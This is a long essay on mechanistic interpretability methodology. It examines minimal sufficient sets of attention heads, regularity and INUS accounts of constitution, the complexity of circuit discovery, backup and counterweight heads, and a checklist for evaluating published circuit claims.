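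The identity of the heads is more informative than their number. All three in GPT-2 small are S-inhibition heads from the 2022 circuit, although the 14 candidates also included several name-movers. That makes sense if Wang and colleagues were right about what these heads do. The S-inhibition heads distinguish the two prompts, and once they have the donor's activations, the later name-movers copy the other name without the researcher changing them directly. A group of name-movers might form another minimal set, but we can't tell from the size of this one. The full table of 16,384 results would show every minimal set among the 14 candidates.

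### Why one sufficient set is cheaper to establish than a lower limit

Larger models have too many heads for a complete table. He and colleagues therefore searched for promising sets in seven models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, using the indirect-object task, capital-city recall and multiple-choice questions. Before the final tests, they wrote down claims such as "some set of at most *k* heads passes", along with how many interventions each would take. They then tested each claim on fresh prompts until the evidence for it was strong enough to keep the risk of a false verdict at 5 per cent or less.

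They certified 220 of 223 claims. The other three concerned the smallest model at a threshold of 98 per cent, where the sets they tested the most times succeeded in 98.0 to 98.1 per cent of tests. Many of the 220 claims follow from others, so they establish less than the total suggests. If some set of at most three heads passes, then some set of at most four does too, and a set that passes at 90 per cent also passes at 80. None of the 220 claims establishes that a set is minimal.

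A claim that some set passes needs only one example. Its cost depends mainly on how far that example is above the threshold. If the set's true success rate is μ, the threshold is τ and the permitted risk of error is α, the average number of interventions is at least

ln(1/α) / [μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))]

For the invented set {1, 2}, with μ = 0.93, τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 540 interventions. For {3, 4, 5}, at 94 per cent, it is about 290. Near the threshold, halving the gap between μ and τ roughly quadruples the number of interventions. In practice, the seed 81 model, whose best pair succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time, took a median of 391 interventions, while GPT-2 small, at 90.5 per cent, took 93,916.

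Researchers more often measure success on a fixed batch of prompts and check whether any set clears the threshold. With many candidates, some set is likely to score above its true success rate by chance. When the best set's true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, at least one set still cleared it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000.

Showing that *no* smaller set passes can take many more interventions than showing that one set does, because every smaller set has to be ruled out. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the seven models, has 336 heads. He and colleagues needed 100 interventions to establish that some set of at most three heads is enough for recalling capitals, 800 to rule out each head on its own, and 114,148 to rule out all 56,280 pairs.

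That is only about two interventions per pair, but two are enough for most pairs because they fail so often. A pair with a true success rate of 90 per cent would fail twice in a row only once in a hundred attempts, so two failures justify rejecting it. Testing thousands of pairs does not increase the risk of wrongly concluding that no pair passes, because the researcher would have to wrongly reject whichever pair does pass. But the number of sets grows quickly with their size. The same model has about 6.3 million groups of three, so ruling them all out at two interventions each would take more than 12 million interventions.

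He and colleagues certified 118 claims that no set of a given size passes. At the 90 per cent threshold, the upper and lower limits on the size of the smallest passing set were equal in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and exactly three in both the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions. For the indirect-object task in the largest model, they could only narrow the number to between two and seven.

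Showing that a sufficient set is *minimal* takes far fewer tests than showing that it is the smallest. For a set of three heads, one has to test only the three single heads and three pairs inside it, however many heads the model has. A regularity theorist can therefore confirm a proposed minimal set fairly easily, but finding all the other minimal sets takes many more tests.

### How hard the search is in general

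Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved limits on finding minimal sets without trying so many combinations. Their proofs cover multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network that makes up a transformer's MLP blocks. They treated each neuron as a component and counted a circuit as sufficient if it gave the same output as the full network with everything else removed.

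Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most *u* neurons for one given input. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but no known method for finding one stays fast for every network as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow.

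If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit is hard, and the problem falls into a class of problems that theorists believe to be harder still. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set sometimes fail on other inputs.

These results are mainly about small circuits. They leave open whether it is hard to find one minimal circuit, whatever its size. But counting all the minimal circuits for a given input is hard, and anyone who could list them could count them. So producing the complete list that the regularity definition calls for is infeasible in general, even if individual minimal circuits turn out to be easy to find.

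Neuroscientists face a similar problem. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding the smallest sets of neurons whose deactivation eliminates a behaviour is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP. The proof relies on the fact that even simulating the neural circuit is hard. A multilayer perceptron is easy to run, so the difficulty of finding its minimal sufficient sets must come from the number of possible combinations of components.

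These proofs all concern the worst case, and a trained network might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The preprint's results for larger models are mixed. A simple search found small sufficient sets in all 16 combinations, but in most of them it could not show that the sets were the smallest.

Adolfi and colleagues describe a weaker kind of circuit that can be found quickly, which they call *quasi-minimal*. It is sufficient and contains at least one known neuron whose removal makes it insufficient, but the rest may include any number of idle neurons. They argue that a popular method of circuit discovery, which removes components one by one when doing so changes little, is well suited to finding such circuits. Finding one gives grounds for counting one of its neurons as a constituent, but not the rest.

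### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality and show which methods reach each of them. Their toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ copies x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ each copy x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ each give 1 when the inputs differ.
- v₆ always gives 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1. Most of the components cancel out, so the network's output always equals x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ when the other components are silent.

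| Circuit | Strongest kind of minimality | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Quasi-minimal | Removing v₁ breaks it, but v₆ is idle |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Locally minimal | Removing any one member breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| {v₂, v₄} | Subset-minimal | No smaller set drawn from it works |
| {v₁} | Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer members |

A subset-minimal circuit is a minimal sufficient set in the sense used so far, and a cardinally minimal one is a smallest sufficient set. Removing components one at a time can end at a locally minimal circuit that still contains a smaller sufficient set. A researcher who reached {v₁, v₂, v₃} would stop there because removing any one member makes the set insufficient, even though v₁ alone is sufficient.

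Harbecke's method also removes members one at a time, but it avoids this problem. If A and B guarantee a phenomenon, then A, B and D guarantee it too, so adding a member never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Hadad and colleagues call a test with this property *monotonic*. The test in the toy network is not monotonic, since {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. This is because v₁ passes only while the other activities are silent, whereas a set that is sufficient in Harbecke's sense guarantees the phenomenon whatever the other activities are doing.

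Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity returns if the test is strict enough. The circuit must match the network on every input in a range, whichever values the other components are given from those they can take on inputs in that range or a wider one. The proof also assumes that combining some components' activations on one input with other components' activations on another always gives a pattern that some input produces. This assumption resembles Harbecke's demand for complete variation, and it may be just as hard to meet in a network whose components depend on one another.

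When a test is monotonic, a single pass through the network is enough to find a minimal set. The researcher tries removing each component in turn and leaves it out if the rest still pass. The set found can depend on the order of removal, and a single pass doesn't show whether there are others. If the invented test with five heads is monotonic, trying head 1 first leads to {3, 4, 5}, while trying head 5 first leads to {1, 2}.

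### Circuits and the sets that block them

We can find evidence of the other minimal sets by looking at what it takes to stop the behaviour. A *blocking set* is a group of components that includes at least one from every faithful circuit, so removing the whole group breaks every circuit. In the invented example, blocking the behaviour requires disabling at least one of heads 1 and 2 and at least one of heads 3, 4 and 5. Six pairs of heads do this: {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}.

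The smallest group that shares a member with all six is {1, 2}, which is also the smallest sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues prove that this *duality* holds for every monotonic test. They also prove the reverse, that the smallest group sharing a member with every circuit is the smallest blocking set. Their method collects small blocking sets and computes the smallest group that shares a member with each of them. If that group passes the test, it is a smallest circuit. If it fails, every circuit must still have at least as many members as it does.

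Together, the six blocking pairs also contain all five heads, including the three that a search for the smallest circuit missed. This is because, with a monotonic test, a component belongs to some minimal circuit exactly when it belongs to some minimal blocking set. Someone looking for constituents could therefore find heads 3, 4 and 5 by disabling pairs of heads, without finding the circuit they form.

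Hadad and colleagues check that a circuit matches the network over a continuous range of inputs. They join the network to a copy of the circuit and use a *verifier*, a program that proves limits on how far the two outputs can differ. They tested the method on small image classifiers. In a classifier of handwritten digits, circuits found by testing sample images averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19 per cent of them stayed faithful when the images could change slightly. Circuits found with the verifier averaged 15.8 neurons and all stayed faithful, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. Verifiers cannot yet handle the largest models, and none of these experiments involved a language model.

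### A published test for INUS conditions

Mackie's vocabulary is also used in this field. The website Mechanistic Validity sets out a framework for judging claims that a component carries out a certain computation. One of its pages, *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions*, specifies a test of whether a component is an INUS condition of a behaviour. Neither that page nor the site's home page names an author.

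Under the specification, a set of components is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when no other components are active. A program would search for all the minimal sufficient sets, remove each member in turn to confirm that the set fails without it, and report how many of the sets each component belongs to. As of May 2026, the page listed the program as a stub, and nobody had written it.

The plan is closer to the regularity definition than a search for the smallest circuit is, because it aims to find every minimal set. But some of its proposed interpretations need correcting. In particular, it treats a component that belongs to exactly one minimal set as a critical point of failure with no backup. In the invented example, each of the five heads belongs to exactly one set, and disabling any one of them leaves the other set intact. A component is critical if it belongs to every minimal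 set.

### Success rates and the rest of the network

Harbecke's definition requires a set of activities to guarantee the phenomenon, but a set of heads that passes at 90 per cent may fail on one prompt in ten. Raising the threshold to 100 per cent would not quite solve this, because swapping every head at the last word only makes the network do what it does on the donor prompt, and GPT-2 small gets about 0.4 per cent of those prompts wrong. One would have to exclude the prompts it gets wrong and find a set that never fails on the rest.

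With a lower threshold, a component can improve performance and still count as redundant. Adding a fourth head in GPT-2 small raises the best success rate from 90.5 to 98.2 per cent, but three heads are enough to meet the 90 per cent threshold. A standard like Salmon's, which keeps whatever changes the probability, would keep a head that made this difference. The choice of threshold therefore determines which contributions are too small to count, and the regularity definition does not allow for that choice.

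The second departure is that the other components keep running in an interchange test, so the three S-inhibition heads are sufficient only given a working network around them. Most of the network therefore belongs in the X₁ of Harbecke's formula, "Φ and X₁". The result is more like one of his mechanism slices, where the touch neurons alone can be sufficient because the experimenter leaves the motor neurons in place. A head that does the same thing on both prompts can never help a set pass, as with Li and Subramani's corrupted inputs. Neither can a head that operates at earlier words, because the experiment intervenes only at the last word.

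An ablation test removes this dependence on the other components, but it puts the network in a state that it may never enter in normal use. A set can then fail because zero was an unusual value for the other components. The two tests can also give different results for the same heads. If Wang and colleagues described the circuit correctly, the three S-inhibition heads that switch the answer nine times out of ten should be unable to produce it when every other head is set to zero, because no head would be left to copy a name.

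## What a circuit result entitles one to say

A published circuit often comes with a claim such as "these heads are how the model picks the right name". The experiment behind it shows only how the output changed when researchers overwrote certain activations. Whether the claim follows depends on which activations they overwrote, what they put in their place and what the rest of the network was doing.

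### From "removing it changes nothing" to "it is not a constituent"

When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the name-mover heads from GPT-2 small in 2022, other heads that had previously contributed little took over much of their function. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) similarly reported in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This surprised them because it happened even in models trained without *dropout*, a technique that silences random units during training and so might teach a network to compensate for missing units.

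In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such backups can hide the effect of removing other heads. GPT-2 small scores the right name an average of 2.57 points higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main name-movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the name-movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

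In a simplified version of the case, either group is enough:

| Main name-movers | Backup heads | Does the model pick the right name? |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | Yes |
| Working | Removed | Yes |
| Removed | Working | Yes |
| Removed | Removed | No |

Removing either the main name-movers or the backups from the intact network changes nothing, so a researcher who tested each group alone would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The regularity definition avoids this mistake. If P is the activity of the main name-movers, B is the activity of the backups, and X is whatever else the task needs, the minimal sufficient conditions are "P and X" and "B and X". The full list, "(P and X) or (B and X)", includes both groups. The definition would include both of a person's kidneys for the same reason.

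The removal test therefore excludes a component only if removing it makes no difference *whichever other components are also missing*. For one of 14 candidate heads, that means checking 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of the others. Gong and colleagues use a shortcut that requires the researcher to name a primary set, here the three name-movers. They measure the effect of removing each other head with the primary set in place and again without it, then rank the heads by how much larger the effect is without it. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact network and 50 per cent for chance. Gong and colleagues also prove that any score based on a component's activation, gradient and individual removal in the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup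 from an irrelevant component.

The shortcut finds backups only for the set of heads the researcher specifies. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads whose removal did about as much damage, the ranking of the known backups fell to slightly below chance.

Redundancy can also be less obvious. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identifies three connections in GPT-2 that together solve the indirect-object task 86.7 per cent of the time with everything else set to zero. Cutting any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. So, given the rest of the network, any two of the three are enough, and each connection belongs to two minimal sufficient sets. This is puzzling because the connections form a single chain, so one cut should break it. An accuracy of 31 per cent is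 also worse than guessing between two names, so the second cut seems to push the model towards the wrong one.

### Backups that were working all along

"Backup" suggests a part that is idle until needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups are *counterweights*, which oppose the main components all the time. When a researcher removes the main components, this opposition weakens, so the counterweights appear to be helping.

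They tested this on language models that judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that account for more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting a core neuron's signal, they varied it by degrees. At a dose λ of 1, the neuron has its normal activation, at −1 it has the activation from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. A downstream component's contribution to the verdict then followed a straight line:

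contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is at the halfway point, and the slope γ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. If a component switched on only when the core was badly weakened, its contribution would stay flat for a while and then rise. Of 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

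The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. They also acknowledge that some other smooth curve might fit as well as a line. Both kinds of response may occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that successively removed ten *retrieval heads*, which fetch information from earlier in the text. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, while other heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so.

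The claim that "removing it changes nothing" is often false of a counterweight. Removing one from an intact network should raise the margin, although accuracy may not change if the model was already giving the right answer. A counterweight figures in a minimal sufficient condition in the same way as the sprinkler in Mackie's house fire. The remaining heads produce the right name only if the suppression is weak, so the condition includes "not-C", where C is strong suppression. In a network, not-C is a state of a particular head, so it also has a location.

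Whether a truly dormant backup is a constituent depends on the range of cases considered. It never makes a difference in undamaged networks, so it counts as a constituent only if the range includes damaged ones. Even then, it helps explain the model's capacity but not a particular answer that the main heads produced while the backup was inactive.

Researchers can reduce the risk of missing such parts by testing in both directions. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into a normal run, and *denoising* puts a normal activation into a corrupted run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising can miss parts that are alternatives, meaning that either one is enough, and that denoising can miss parts that work only together. It also proves that the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour needs only one part from each group of alternatives, which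 is another reason not to treat that circuit as a list of constituents.

### From "this circuit suffices" to "this is the mechanism"

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which made it small enough for them to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

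They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 matches that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but more than one interpretation remained.

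The 85 circuits should not worry a regularity theorist much. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, including any with idle members, so there may be far fewer minimal ones. Harbecke's definition also allows for a list of alternatives. The 535.8 interpretations are a bigger problem, because minimal sufficiency determines which parts are on the list but not what they compute.

The same problem arises outside toy examples. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between such explanations mainly by whether they are simple, whether they predict new data, and whether changing their details would make them worse. Prediction seems the most useful of these for circuits, since rival accounts of what a head computes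 should predict different results for some new input or intervention. In the XOR experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation.

### Alternative realisations or badly chosen parts

Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 by penalising their search program for reusing connections it had already selected. For the indirect-object task, it found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each scored 100 per cent with everything else set to zero. The two sets shared only 96 connections, and after 20 searches, 11 were common to all the sets. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all present and active in normal operation.

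Their figures suggest that the two sets are not independent routes, each able to work if the other is removed. When they removed the first set and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to the second set, or that set works only while the rest of the network is silent. If the latter, the set is not sufficient in Harbecke's sense.

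Many sufficient sets can also arise when a researcher divides one mechanism too finely. Suppose six neurons each add one point towards an answer, and the answer changes at three points. Any three neurons are then enough, which gives 20 minimal sets, including ten pairs of sets with no neuron in common. If the answer changes at four points instead, the same neurons give 15 minimal sets, and any two of them share at least two neurons. In both cases, the network is better described as adding up six contributions than as having 20 or 15 mechanisms. All six neurons are constituents either way, so the list of constituents is more stable than the list of sets.

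Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a pattern like this in three language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question, set them to the activations they have when the model is asked only for the intermediate step, and tested all 4,096 subsets. In one model, four neurons were enough to change "Scar" to "Simba". Across the models, all 12 neurons together changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and 17 of these had two minimal sets that shared no neurons.

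Such separate sets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in only four of the 13 where its preference was larger. The study is small, and Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. But the six-neuron example would lead us to expect this pattern, and the neurons' effects did roughly add up. By contrast, removing both the name-movers and their backups does much more damage than the effects of removing each group alone would suggest, which is a sign that one group really can replace the other.

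A third possibility is that the researcher has grouped several behaviours under one name. Without their three-connection core, Chen and colleagues could not find a good circuit for the whole indirect-object task, but they could when they treated "Mary and John went…" and "John and Mary went…" as separate tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a broader test with 136 pairs of task variants in three models. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other, and for some pairs neither circuit worked on the other's variant. In those pairs, the two circuits probably explain different behaviours.

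### Deciding when two interpretations are equivalent

Two circuits that look different may still carry out the same procedure. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes, as a minimal standard for finding the same circuit in two models, that the components do the same job, wherever they are. By that standard, two heads in one model and three in another could be the same mechanism. But applying the standard requires already knowing what the components do.

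Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid this requirement. They propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so their test, called Congruity, uses samples:

1. Take two models and make a variant of each by altering components outside its circuit. The variant should still carry out the same procedure.
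2. Compare the models' internal activations, and ask whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.
3. Repeat with new variants. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. If the comparison comes out either way equally often, the score is 1.

The test was calibrated on 600 small transformers that checked whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Each model used one of six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Models with the same procedure scored high against each other. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 against each other, while sorting against counting averaged 0.01. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. The low score between families agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in them.

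The test is promising for comparing models, but it can't show which of two circuits in the same model is the mechanism. Its first step assumes that altering anything outside the circuit leaves the procedure unchanged. If we accept both of Chen and colleagues' sets as circuits, running either one alone gives a variant of the same model, and the two variants count as equivalent by assumption. If a circuit omits a backup, changes to that backup will also count as harmless.

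*From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) describes each circuit explicitly by what its components do and how they are arranged. One can then state what two findings have in common, though the comparison is only as good as the description of what each component does.

### From "it affects the output" to "it constitutes the behaviour"

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes an interchange test that copies one component's activation from "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries information that affects the answer. But the component acts in an earlier layer, and the last layer produces the answer. The experiment therefore shows that an earlier event made a difference to a later one, which is ordinary causation.

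Someone who defines constitution as causal betweenness needs little more than a successful interchange to call a component a constituent. On that definition, the component must respond to the prompt and affect the answer. A successful interchange supports both, because an activation stored from another prompt can change the answer only if it differs from the one it replaces.

Setting an activation to zero supports only the second. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave a smaller model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those activations hardly vary from one question to the next. These neurons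 are standing conditions, like the bicycle's bottom bracket, so the accounts would disagree about whether they are constituents.

On the causal betweenness view, a circuit explanation is a kind of causal explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require. A regularity theorist who wants to distinguish constitution from causation must define the behaviour carefully. If the behaviour is the appearance of "Mary" at the output, the heads act before it and are among its causes. They can be constituents only if the behaviour is the whole process from reading the prompt to producing the name.

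But then the output is only a sign that the process has occurred, and it can mislead. A researcher could make the model produce "Mary" by overwriting the last layer, without any indirect-object identification taking place. Interchange tests have a subtler version of this problem. When the donor's activations make the model answer "John" to a prompt whose right answer is "Mary", the model has not identified the indirect object of that prompt. The result shows which heads determine the choice of name. To conclude that these heads are part of the normal process, one has to assume that the rest of the network uses their output in the usual way.

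### Interventions and regularities

Millière and Buckner's case for interventions seems to count against regularity accounts in general. They hold that a mechanism explains a phenomenon by showing how it arises, whereas a regularity only describes which things occur together and gives no guidance about how to control the phenomenon. The interventionist view they adopt from Woodward gives causation a direction, because changing the effect does not change the cause. It also explains why finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word.

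Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, think that even interventions leave too many questions unanswered. They want researchers to distinguish whether a component matters, what it does and how it depends on other components, and to treat the choice of components as a hypothesis. In one of their examples from neuroscience, suddenly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song, but birds with permanent damage there recover their song. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other circuits. In another example, experimenters silenced an area of the mouse brain that prepares movements. Its activity soon recovered when they silenced one side, but did not recover in time when they silenced both. Comparing the two experiments showed that the sides are partly redundant and that one can restore the other.

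A regularity theorist can reply that the definition concerns which combinations of activities guarantee the phenomenon, whether or not people happen to observe them. In a network, researchers produce those combinations by intervening, so the interventions are evidence for the regularities. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (2019) similarly distinguishes a mechanistic explanation in neuroscience from the source of the evidence for it.

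The reply can go further, because interventionists need combinations too. Changing a dormant backup affects the output only if someone holds the main heads silent. To say when the backup matters, an interventionist has to describe the settings of the other heads, and a list of minimal sufficient conditions does this concisely. The list also shows that the two groups can replace each other, which doesn't follow from the fact that each makes a difference under some conditions. The mouse experiment supports the same point, since its result came from comparing one-sided with two-sided silencing.

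This reply requires the regularities to cover runs that would never occur unless someone intervened, since otherwise they couldn't exclude by-products that always accompany a constituent. An interventionist can fairly say that the regularity theorist has borrowed the important idea from interventionism. Still, Millière and Buckner's objection is stronger against conclusions drawn from correlations alone than against Harbecke's definition. Researchers can produce any combination they like in a network, so the two sides should agree about most components even if they disagree about what makes something a constituent.

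Hu and colleagues demand an account of a component's role, which neither side's criterion provides. To give one, a researcher has to say what operation a head performs and predict which later activations should and should not change when someone interferes with it.

### A checklist for published circuit claims

1. **What is the behaviour?** Look for the inputs, the measure of success and the threshold. Check whether the circuit also works on reworded prompts and other variants of the task.
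2. **What replaced the activations?** Zeroing can reveal a dependence on neurons that hardly respond to the input. Yavuz recommends also trying values from other inputs of the same kind.
3. **What were the controls?** Random components should match the circuit in number and layer. If the claim concerns a direction in the activations, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends comparing it with one fitted to scrambled labels. It also warns that finding no difference means little if the measurement was too coarse to detect one.
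4. **How large was the model's original preference?** A slight preference is easy to overturn, so many small sets may appear sufficient.
5. **Did the researchers remove components together?** If they removed them only one at a time, they can't rule out the ones that seemed to do nothing.
6. **Does "minimal" mean that every smaller subset failed?** Removing one member at a time may not be enough to show this.
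7. **Did they look for other circuits?** If they found some, check whether each still works when the others are disabled, and when the rest of the network is running.
8. **Did they test what the components do?** An effect on the output supports "this head matters". "This head copies the name" needs a prediction that could have failed.
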